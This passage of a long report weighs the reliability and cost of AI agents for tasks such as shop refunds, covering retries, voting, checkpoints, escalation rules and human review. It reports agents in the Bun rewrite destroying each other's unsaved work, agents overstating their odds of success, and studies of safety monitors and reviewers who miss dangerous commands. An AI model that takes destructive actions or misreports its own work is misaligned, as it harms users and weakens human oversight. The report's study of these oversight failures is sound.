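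An older METR result points the other way. METR rated its tasks by messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate to the others, according to Todd's essay on METR's graph. If the same is true of real work, real-world performance trails the benchmarks by a fixed delay. At the current doubling time of about 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. However, none of the tasks in that analysis was as messy as original research, so the result may not extend to the work OpenAI's researchers do.

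For the refund shop, the kind of work probably matters more than which of these views is right. OpenAI's agents were three times as likely to succeed at watching training runs as at writing serving code. Refunds follow a written policy and leave a clear record, so they may be easier for an agent than research tasks of the same length. The shop can only find out by running its own tests.

### Customer service and back-office work

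No independent study seems to report both a success rate for agents on live refunds or other back-office work and the number of cases behind it. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell the agents. These companies often quote a resolution rate, usually the share of requests the agent closes without passing them to a person.

An agent's resolution rate can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests. The agent passes 300 to employees and closes the other 700, 50 of them wrongly. Its resolution rate is 70%, and its success rate on the requests it closed is 93%. If it instead passes on only 100 requests and closes 900, 200 of them wrongly, its resolution rate rises to 90% but its success rate falls to 78%. A buyer should ask the vendor how many requests the agent closed and how many of those were later found to be wrong.

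The closest substitute with a stated number of tasks is a simulation in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026), which tested models as customer support agents for an imaginary online retailer of computer parts. People with customer support experience wrote the 150 tasks, and a language model graded the results using detailed human-written instructions. In December 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks.

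Weaker models often used the shop's tools incorrectly, while stronger ones usually found the right information but misunderstood it. For example, GPT-5 had to find support tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because a child had ordered something without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but didn't recognise it as a return.

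In another task, a customer who wanted a new graphics card added that the name on the account should be Sarah Kim. GPT-5 took this as a request to change the account name, but the customer was only giving a name to look up. After a misunderstanding like that, an unsupervised agent with permission to edit accounts could make the wrong change without anyone noticing.

The 40% figure is a poor estimate for current agents on ordinary refunds, because the models tested are about a year old and many of the tasks were harder than a refund. Surge AI produced both the study and the simulated shop, which can be used to train models as well as test them. The types of mistakes the agents made are more useful than the figure, because a shop can include similar cases in its own test.

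Ritchie and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 people who build or run agents in real businesses. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps, about the length of the shop's simplest refund, before a person had to step in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The developers limited their agents to keep them reliable.

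## Raising reliability with retries, votes and checkpoints

Limiting an agent to short jobs makes it more reliable but leaves longer jobs to people. A company can instead use more computation on each job by running the agent again after a failure, letting several runs vote on an answer, or checking the work at intervals and redoing only the part that went wrong. All three methods work well when failures are random but poorly when the agent makes the same mistake every time.

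### What a success costs when an agent can try again

Suppose a program can tell, at almost no cost, whether a run has succeeded. The agent can then repeat the task until it gets it right. An agent with a success rate of *p* needs 1/p runs on average, so

cost per success = a / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this ratio to compare models and human experts. At $1 a run, an agent that gets only one refund in ten right would cost $10 per correct refund, less than half the cost of an employee. Without the check, the same agent would cost the shop $181 per refund.

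On longer tasks each run costs more and the agent needs more runs. Suppose the agent costs a fixed amount for every hour the task would take a person. If the hazard is constant, as in Ord's half-life model, the agent stays cheaper than a person up to a task length of

T50 × log2(human rate ÷ agent rate)

For an agent that has a T50 of 16 hours and costs a tenth of the human hourly rate, the limit is 53 hours. On tasks of that length, one run in ten succeeds, and ten runs cost as much as the person. Cutting the agent's price by another factor of ten would double the limit to 106 hours. Doubling T50 would too, and would take less than four months at the recent pace.

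If the hazard falls with task length, long tasks succeed more often and the limit is higher. But the cost of checking each attempt, which the formula leaves out, matters more. The next table gives the longest task on which retries still cost less than a person, again for a T50 of 16 hours.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at a tenth of the human rate, free check | 53 hours | 118 hours | 200 hours |
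| Same agent, each check costs 20% of the human work | 28 hours | 40 hours | 42 hours |
| Free agent, same check | 37 hours | 65 hours | 79 hours |

The larger figures are extrapolations well beyond METR's longest tasks, but a time-consuming check clearly lowers the limit on all three curves. The limit varies almost fourfold between curves when the check is free, but is between 28 and 42 hours on all of them when the check takes a fifth as long as the work. In that case, even an agent that cost nothing to run could not restore the limit reached with a free check.

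### Why each new try is worth less

The formula a/p assumes that every task is equally hard, so a failed task is as likely to succeed next time as any other. METR's results for GPT-5, whose T50 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, don't fit this assumption. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

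Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its success rate on a single try is 50%, but most of the tasks it retries after failing are ones it can never do.

| Tries allowed | Success if all tasks are equally hard | Success with METR's three groups | Runs spent per added success, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
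| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 58.3% | 6 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 10 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 64.6% | 18 |

This agent can't get above 67%, no matter how many times it tries. If all tasks were equally hard, each additional success would take two runs, regardless of how many tries came before.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, proves that allowing more attempts always raises the average cost per success if tasks differ in difficulty, each attempt costs the same and the agent learns nothing from its failures. Huang also measured the effect by replaying four recorded runs of a GPT-5 coding agent on each of 500 software repair tasks. Allowing four tries instead of one raised the share of completed tasks from 59.7% to 70.0%, and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32.

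The last successes cost much more than that average. Each additional task solved cost $3.02 on the second try, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. Even $10.14 is little compared with the cost of a programmer's time, so a company might sensibly allow all four tries. However, the replay stopped when the benchmark's own tests passed, and a company fixing a new bug may not have such tests. These retries also started from scratch, and ones that included the error message from the last attempt might do better.

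The shop can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop retrying. After a failed run, it can pay an employee $24 to do the task or try another $1 run. If a program checks the result for free, another run saves money on average when its chance of success is above about 4%. If an employee has to check the result for $4, the chance must be above about 21%.

### When the check lets errors through

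Most automatic checks are imperfect. They accept some wrong results and reject some correct ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what happens when an agent retries until such a check accepts its answer. If the check catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly rejects a share *w* of the correct results, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − d) / [(1 − p)(1 − d) + p(1 − w)]

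Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 90% of the time, and its check catches 80% of errors but also rejects 5% of correct refunds. Then 2.3% of accepted refunds are wrong, which is low enough for the shop to drop its human reviewer, and the agent needs 1.14 runs per refund on average.

This result depends on each retry being a fresh attempt. The agent that fails on every gift-card order, a tenth of the total, produces the same wrong refund each time. Suppose the checker is another model that misses one error in five at random. Each retry then gives the wrong refund another chance of being accepted. If the agent retries until the checker accepts, all the gift-card orders eventually get wrong refunds. With a limit of three tries, 4.9% of all refunds go out wrong. If the shop sends a refund to an employee after its first rejection, only 2% do.

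### Letting several runs vote

Voting doesn't need a check. The shop runs the agent three times on the same request and follows the majority decision. Each run must only propose a decision, and the payment software acts after the vote, because three runs with access to the payment system might refund the customer three times.

If each run is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three are right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). That is almost exactly the accuracy the shop needs to drop its reviewer, and running the agent three times costs only $2 more per refund.

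Now suppose that half of the errors are shared, so that on 5% of requests every run is wrong. On the other 95%, each run errs independently about 5.3% of the time. The majority is then right on only 94.2% of requests, and adding more votes cannot raise that figure above 95%.

| Arrangement for a 90% agent | Success rate before any review | Expected cost per refund |
|---|---|---|
| One run, unsupervised | 90% | $21.00 |
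| One run, with a reviewer | 90% | $10.60 |
| Vote of three, independent errors, unsupervised | 97.2% | $8.60 |
| Vote of three, half of the errors shared, unsupervised | 94.2% | $14.52 |

The vote is better value than the reviewer if the errors are independent, but the shop should keep the reviewer if half of them are shared.

### How often models make the same mistake

Repeated runs of one model can give nearly identical answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models voted on people's behalf, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters. Using five runs served the worst-represented group no better than using one. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows and chose a plan by majority vote. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in a second set of runs on 24 of 25 tasks.

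Votes with correlated errors count for less, just as correlated test runs do. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics competition for AI, reports that eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. It also reports that giving each run a different problem-solving strategy didn't help, though this should have made the errors less alike. Different procedures can make a difference in other settings. In the workflow study, GPT-4o mini repeated the wrong winner on only 5 of 22 tasks when it planned differently.

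Using models from different companies adds less than the number of models suggests, because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly more often than a single judge. Ten judgements from weaker open models were worth 3.5 independent ones, but those models were far less accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. Voting may therefore become less useful as models improve, though they will also need it less.

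A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way of telling which.

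Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote's accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. On a set of hard mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2%. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be from 3% to 8%. Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to calculate this limit, because two groups of models with the same correlations can fail together at different rates. In practice, combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

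These studies cover questions with one right answer, so the correlation for refunds could be higher or lower. The shop can estimate it by running the agent twice on past refunds. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that just two calls per case give a good deal of information about whether voting is worthwhile. With 380 refunds and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, both runs would fail on about four refunds if errors are independent, and on about 20 if half of the errors are shared.

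### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it.

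The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made a separate call for every move. At each step they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins with a lead of *k* is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of making a million moves in a row without an error. If it votes on each move until one answer leads by three votes, it errs about once in a billion moves and finishes the puzzle 99.9% of the time. A billion moves would need a lead of only four. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs need surprisingly few extra votes per step to stay reliable, if the assumptions hold.

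Meyerson and colleagues chose a task where these conditions hold. Every prompt contained the winning strategy, so the model only had to apply it. Each call needed only the position of the disks and the previous move, and all the steps were of the same kind. Answers could be compared exactly, so votes were easy to count. The researchers also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run.

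Above all, the errors were nearly independent. In two runs of the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. The researchers also threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these signs of confusion often went with shared errors. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle without AI, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a known plan. They leave open how many real jobs split into such small steps. If each call covers several moves, two votes agree only when the whole sequence matches, and the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

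A refund dispute has few of these properties. The shop can't write down the right strategy for every complaint, and two sensible replies to a customer will rarely match word for word. If the refund policy is ambiguous, the agent may misread it the same way on every run. Voting works better for smaller steps, such as reading an order number from a photograph of a receipt.

### How far apart to space the checks

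On a long job, the agent can save copies of its work, called checkpoints, at intervals. If the work fails a check, the agent can go back to the last good checkpoint, and otherwise it continues. Frequent checks add a lot of overhead, but if the checks are far apart, each error wastes a lot of work.

Suppose errors show up only at a check, and the agent then redoes everything since the last one. The cheapest number of steps between checks is roughly

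√(check cost ÷ (step failure rate × step cost))

If a check costs $4, each step costs $1 and one step in 1,000 fails, the cheapest spacing between checks is √4,000, or about 63 steps. Checking then costs about 6.3 cents per step, and redoing faulty work costs about the same.

| Steps between checks | Cost of 1,000 correct steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | $5,005 |
| 10 | $1,414 |
| 63 | $1,133 |
| 250 | $1,305 |
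| 1,000 | $2,731 |

The company needs only a rough estimate of the failure rate, because checking at twice or half the frequency the formula gives adds only about 3% to the cost.

The rule has a long history in scientific computing. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives J. W. Young's classic version, in which the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between errors). The formula includes the factor of two because a crash is noticed at once and wastes only half an interval on average. An agent's silent error wastes the whole interval, so the checks should be closer together.

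Zhao and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers, where the model got about 5% of the steps wrong. For checks that cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, they predicted that the best spacing would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and each prediction matched the cheapest spacing they measured. Without checks, the model completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. Checking every four steps raised that to 99 and increased the average cost from 16 to the equivalent of 25 model calls. The checks were done by a program that made no mistakes, and few businesses can arrange checks that reliable.

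Checkpoints also make retries more efficient. With a constant hazard, an agent with a T50 of 16 hours needs ten runs on average to complete a 53-hour job attempted as a whole. If it does the job in ten parts, with a check after each, it needs only 1.26 runs per part. Splitting the job without checks gains nothing, and could do harm if each part is as risky as a fresh task of that length. In that case, on the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the chance of getting all ten parts right at the first attempt is 3%, compared with 24% for the undivided job.

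An ordinary ten-step refund run costs $1, or 10 cents per step, and succeeds 97.2% of the time, so about one step in 350 fails. For a $4 check, the formula gives a best spacing of about 120 steps, which is longer than the whole job. But the formula counts only wasted computation, and the shop is mainly worried about losing $200 to a wrong payment. Any check should therefore come just before the agent pays.

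### What a checkpoint cannot restore

Going back to a checkpoint restores the agent's own files and notes, but not money it has sent, because the bank keeps its own records and doesn't have to change them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that payments, messages and deletions often can't literally be undone, since the agent doesn't own the systems involved. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

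Restoring an agent can make things worse. According to Wang and colleagues, an agent that returns to a checkpoint may repeat an action it has already completed, including a payment. Ordinary payment software prevents this by recognising repeated requests, but an agent writes its request anew each time, and a slightly different version may look like a new request. The shop can reduce the risk by having its payment system allow only one refund per customer request, whatever the agent writes.

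When an action can't be undone, a company can prepare a second action that offsets it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing such a compensating action with every action that affects an outside system. For example, the shop could charge a customer's card to recover a refund it should not have paid. The customer may dispute the charge or have cancelled the card, so this only reduces the expected loss.

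Sometimes the checkpoint contains the mistake. Restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough to fix only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### How tests let agents rewrite Bun

In May 2026, agents supervised by one engineer took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript software. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Anthropic owns Bun, and the agents used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so this is the developer's account of its own product.

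The old program had 535,496 lines of code. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the code but not the reasoning behind it, which made them less likely to accept the writer's assumptions.

About two minutes after the agents started on the full program, they began to overwrite each other's work by using commands that discard or set aside unsaved changes. Sumner stopped them, changed their instructions and restarted them. None of the first complete draft worked.

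Bun's tests made these failures tolerable. The test suite makes more than a million checks of what the program does, and because it is written in a third language, TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version without changes. The agents could run it, fix what failed and run it again. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed the whole suite on all six types of computer, without skipping or deleting any tests. No user depended on the new code until then, so a failed attempt wasted only computation.

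Sumner estimates the bill for the port at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the port saved about $435,000, before subtracting the cost of Sumner's own time and the later reviews.

The tests did miss some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the port and broke because of it. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a feature depended on a line of code inside a check that Rust removes from the version for users, so it worked for the developers and failed for some customers. The reviewing agents used the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to missing the same errors.

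At the assumed salaries, the 19 regressions would have had to cost about $23,000 each to cancel the savings. They probably cost much less, but a serious fault could have been expensive. Willison (2026) found that the Rust version was already running inside Claude Code, and he estimated that it was on millions of devices.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output, and when he found a problem he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. Nobody could have read a million new lines in that time. He could merge them because the tests, written over several years for human-written code, already defined what a correct result was.

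The shop could automate part of its own checking in the same way. A program can compare each refund with the order and payment records, but it can't determine whether the customer dropped the kettle.

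## Choosing which cases a person still sees

The shop can't automate all of its checking, but it doesn't have to check every refund equally. The break-even success rates describe averages over many refunds, but they also apply to a single refund if the shop knows that refund's chance of success. A refund that the agent would get right 99 times in 100 needs no reviewer, even if the agent's average is only 90%.

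### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

C. K. Chow gave the underlying rule for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine can name a character or reject it, which leaves the decision to a person. If a correct answer costs nothing, the machine should reject whenever

chance of being right < 1 − (cost of a rejection ÷ cost of an error)

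*Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses the same threshold for AI agents that can either act or hand a decision to a person. Having an employee handle a refund costs $24, including the cost of the employee's own mistakes, and a wrong refund costs $200. The agent should therefore escalate any refund it has less than an 88% chance of getting right. The earlier figure was 88.5% because it included the $1 cost of running the agent, which is already spent by the time the agent escalates.

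The shop can also have someone review the agent's decision. It should then have an employee handle the refund if the agent's chance of success is below 66%, have someone review the agent's decision if the chance is between 66% and 97.2%, and let the agent work alone if it is higher.

Suppose the agent gets 90% of 1,000 refunds right. It gets 99% of the 800 easy ones right, but 54% of the 200 hard ones.

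| Arrangement for 1,000 refunds | Cost | Wrong refunds that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone on all | $21,000 | 100 |
| Reviewer checks all | $10,600 | 20 |
| Agent alone on easy ones, reviewer checks hard ones | $8,552 | 26 |
| Agent alone on easy ones, employees do hard ones | $7,200 | 12 |

The last arrangement costs $3,400 less than reviewing everything and lets fewer errors through, because employees handle the hard refunds much better than the agent and its reviewer together.

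This assumes that the shop knows which refunds are hard. Skipping review saves $2.56 on an easy refund but adds about $62 to the cost of a hard one, so one hard refund mistaken for an easy one cancels the savings from 24 easy refunds. If a sorting program correctly flags four in five hard refunds and wrongly flags one in ten easy ones, the agent fails on 3.4% of the refunds left to it. That is above the 2.8% limit, so the shop does best to keep reviewing every refund. If the program flags nine in ten hard refunds, sorting saves about $600.

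Chow's rule has the same weakness. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, the rule isn't appropriate when a system only estimates its chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class of case and reports better results on satellite and aerial images. The shop could likewise set a stricter threshold for gift-card refunds if the agent tends to be overconfident about them.

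### How well agents predict their own failures

The simplest forecast is the agent's own confidence. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested it on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote a change to the code, then another copy examined the change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of rating a success above a failure |
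|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column, where a coin toss would score 50%, matters most for sorting. The shop can correct for overconfidence by comparing past ratings with results. If refunds rated at 95% turn out to be correct 80% of the time, it can treat a 95% rating as 80%. But no correction helps if correct and incorrect refunds get the same ratings.

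All three models scored slightly better, at 53% to 64%, when they estimated their odds of success before starting, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is. Asking the model to look for bugs sometimes helped. In one task, a change that turned out to fail added a field to a list. An ordinary reviewing agent gave it an 85% chance of being right, while an agent told to find problems gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

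Newer models give more realistic confidence ratings, but they have not consistently become better at telling their successes from their failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability generally improved on tau-bench, the customer-service test, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The shop's work is closer to tau-bench, though the tau-bench result comes from only 26 tasks.

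Training can improve the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for confidence ratings that matched how its runs ended. On recorded runs in three simulated settings, the trained model rated a step from a successful run above one from a failed run between 68% and 85% of the time, up from about 50% before training. But in two of the settings, a step's position and the length of the output predicted success at least as well.

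In a further experiment, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The shop could therefore use this forecast to send hard refunds to employees at the start, but not to spot the occasional failure on an easy one.

An agent can also escalate by stopping to ask a question. In half a million sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests Claude has some awareness of difficulty, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of programmers' sessions with coding agents, found that agents stopped themselves much less often than in Anthropic's data.

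### Using old records to decide what to escalate

A company may be able to forecast errors from its own records before it has an agent. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) did this in *The Stochastic Gap* with a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases and about 1.6 million events, such as receiving an invoice or changing a price.

Their rule escalates a decision if the records contain fewer than 50 similar situations, if a lot of money is at stake, or if employees did many different things in that situation. They measure this last kind of uncertainty in bits. One bit is equivalent to a choice between two equally common actions, and two bits to a choice among four. The expected cost of a purchase is then

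agent cost × decisions + extra human cost × escalated decisions + error penalty × the agent's unescalated errors

A looser rule reduces the middle term and increases the last one. To see by how much, Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from the older 80% of purchases and tested it on the rest. The agent always took the most common next action, and they counted each action as right if the employee had done the same.

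| Uncertainty allowed | Decisions passed to a person, per purchase | Purchases with no agent error | Purchases completed with no error and no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Going from 1.5 to 2 bits saves 0.76 human decisions per purchase but spoils six more purchases in every 100. The change therefore saves money only if a spoiled purchase costs less than paying for about 13 human decisions. At the shop's $4 per decision, that limit is about $51, so a company whose errors cost $200 each should keep the stricter 1.5-bit rule.

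The records predicted the agent's accuracy at single steps well, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. The success rates are a poor guide to real agents because this agent only counted past actions, while a language model can read an invoice, and because an employee may have had several acceptable choices. The calculation also assumes that people always get the escalated decisions right.

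A small share of decisions can also keep people involved in most purchases. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 bits let the agent act in 33 more situations, mostly around creating orders and recording goods and invoices. These situations made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of purchases passed through at least one. A company that wants fewer escalations should look first for situations like these, which many cases pass through.

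### Taking over during a run

A refund that looked easy at the start can become doubtful halfway through, for example if the agent finds two orders for the same kettle. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a threshold for an agent that can hand its work to a more reliable one at any step. With an employee in that role, the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below

employee's success rate − (cost of handing over ÷ L) + (cost of the agent's remaining steps ÷ L)

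With ten steps left at 10 cents each, the shop's threshold is 98% − 10% + 0.5%, or 88.5%, and it falls to 88% by the last step. The cost of the remaining steps hardly matters, so the decision to hand over depends almost entirely on how the chance of success changes as the agent works. The formula compares handing over now with finishing the job, and leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. That option is valuable when the next step is a harmless lookup, but not when it is the payment.

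*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies how past errors should affect this decision. In their model, each error raises the rate of further errors for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In one recorded run, a coding agent tried to open a file in the wrong place, although it had already found the right place. It later reported that a login setup was missing from code that contained it.

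Yan and colleagues tested whether such history helps predict errors by comparing forecasts with and without it on two sets of recorded runs. One had 78 test sessions with 52 errors, and the other had 9,017 decisions with 270 failures. History improved the forecasts on both. The evidence is preliminary because the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional, and the researchers tried other versions of the analysis before settling on this one.

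They then trained a program to decide when a person should take over a simulated project and when to hand it back. The scores below combine the project's quality with its costs and risks, and higher is better.

| Who controls the project | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with a person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, using error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
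| AI throughout | −98.1 | |
| Person throughout | | −96.0 |

Switching control between the person and the AI without considering the timing of past errors was worse than leaving a person in control throughout. The best policy also depended heavily on the fixed cost of human control. When the simulated project started with the AI in control, raising that cost from 25% below the standard value to 25% above it cut the share of time a person was in control from 76% to 14%.

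These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that checking makes later errors less likely and that the supervisor learns of each error immediately. The second assumption fails for silent errors, so a shop could use this approach only for problems it can see, such as failed lookups or rejected payments.

Claude Code has a simple rule for when to return decisions to a person. In its auto mode, a second model checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

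A person who takes over late may not be able to repair the damage. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Employees could generally make up for the agent's technical limits, but were much less effective once a customer was upset. They did better when they stepped in on their own initiative, before the software escalated the chat. One group of escalated chats took 40.8% longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start. If the shop's hard refunds took employees that much longer, each would cost about $8 more, which would use up nearly half the savings from sorting.

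### When reviewers miss errors

All of these rules depend on the reviewer noticing what is wrong with a case. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images often miss a target if it rarely appears. An agent's reviewer has the same problem, and it gets worse as the agent improves. At a 99% success rate, the reviewer sees about 99 correct refunds for every wrong one.

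In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid programmers worked with Claude Code, and one permission request showed each of them a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the programmers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model that checks commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing a feature of its own product, and the programmers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But actual users also approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

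The experiment also indicates that a person may add little to a good automatic check. The checking model missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those, or about 5%. If the shop's reviewer caught errors at that rate, reviewing would never be the shop's cheapest option.

A review that misses more errors is worth less. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the success rate at which the shop can drop the review falls from 97.2% to 94.4%, even though the agent is no safer. When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a refund costs on average $7.80 with the better reviewer, $11.40 with the worse one and $11 with no review. Restoring the poor review to its old standard would therefore save $3.60 per refund, compared with 40 cents for dropping it.

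The shop can measure the catch rate by adding refunds it knows are wrong to the reviewer's queue and blocking their payment. If the reviewer catches 20 out of 50, the rate is about 40%. Showing the reviewer only the hard refunds may also raise the catch rate, because 46% of them are wrong, compared with 10% of all refunds, which gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert.

### Review queues

Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard that scores the risk of each action an agent takes and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer, who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate. The best threshold therefore depends on how many the reviewer has already handled, and escalating more cases can make the whole system less safe.

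In the example of 1,000 refunds, suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when checking only the 200 hard ones, but 40% when checking all 1,000. Reviewing everything now lets 60 wrong refunds through and costs $17,800, while reviewing only the hard ones lets 26 through and costs $8,552.

Sending more refunds to a reviewer also makes each one wait longer. At $40 an hour, a $4 check takes six minutes, so one reviewer can check ten refunds an hour. If refunds arrive at random and some checks take longer than others, the standard formula for a queue gives an average wait of 24 minutes when eight arrive an hour, and almost two hours when 9.5 do. An agent that becomes slightly more cautious, and so refers more refunds, can therefore overload a reviewer who seemed to be coping, and a reviewer with a long queue is likely to rush.

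Developers describe similar pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed people who use coding agents. Those who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

### How people grant agents more autonomy

People tend to supervise an agent less as they grow comfortable with it, usually without measuring its success rate. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes developers who began by approving every edit and command, then switched to the autonomous mode at their own pace. Automatic approval similarly rose among experienced Claude Code users.

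Some of that trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But convenience is also a reason for it. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, according to Anthropic.

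Users who let an agent write all the code still do some supervising. In *SWE-chat*, they pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Despite these objections, a scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of the agent's code, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone.

How much an agent can do alone also depends on who gives it instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Claude rated the user's expertise and the outcome of each. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate or greater expertise. A success rate measured with expert users may therefore overstate how often the agent succeeds for everyone else.

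*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats one practitioner's rule that an agent may take a type of action alone once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but that irreversible actions always need approval. No measurements support the 95% threshold. The approval rate also depends on how careful the reviewers are, so inattentive reviewers can make an agent look ready to work alone. If reviewers never reject good work, a 95% approval rate means that the agent fails 6.25% of the time when they catch 80% of errors, and 12.5% of the time when they catch 40%.

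### Spot checks on the cases nobody sees

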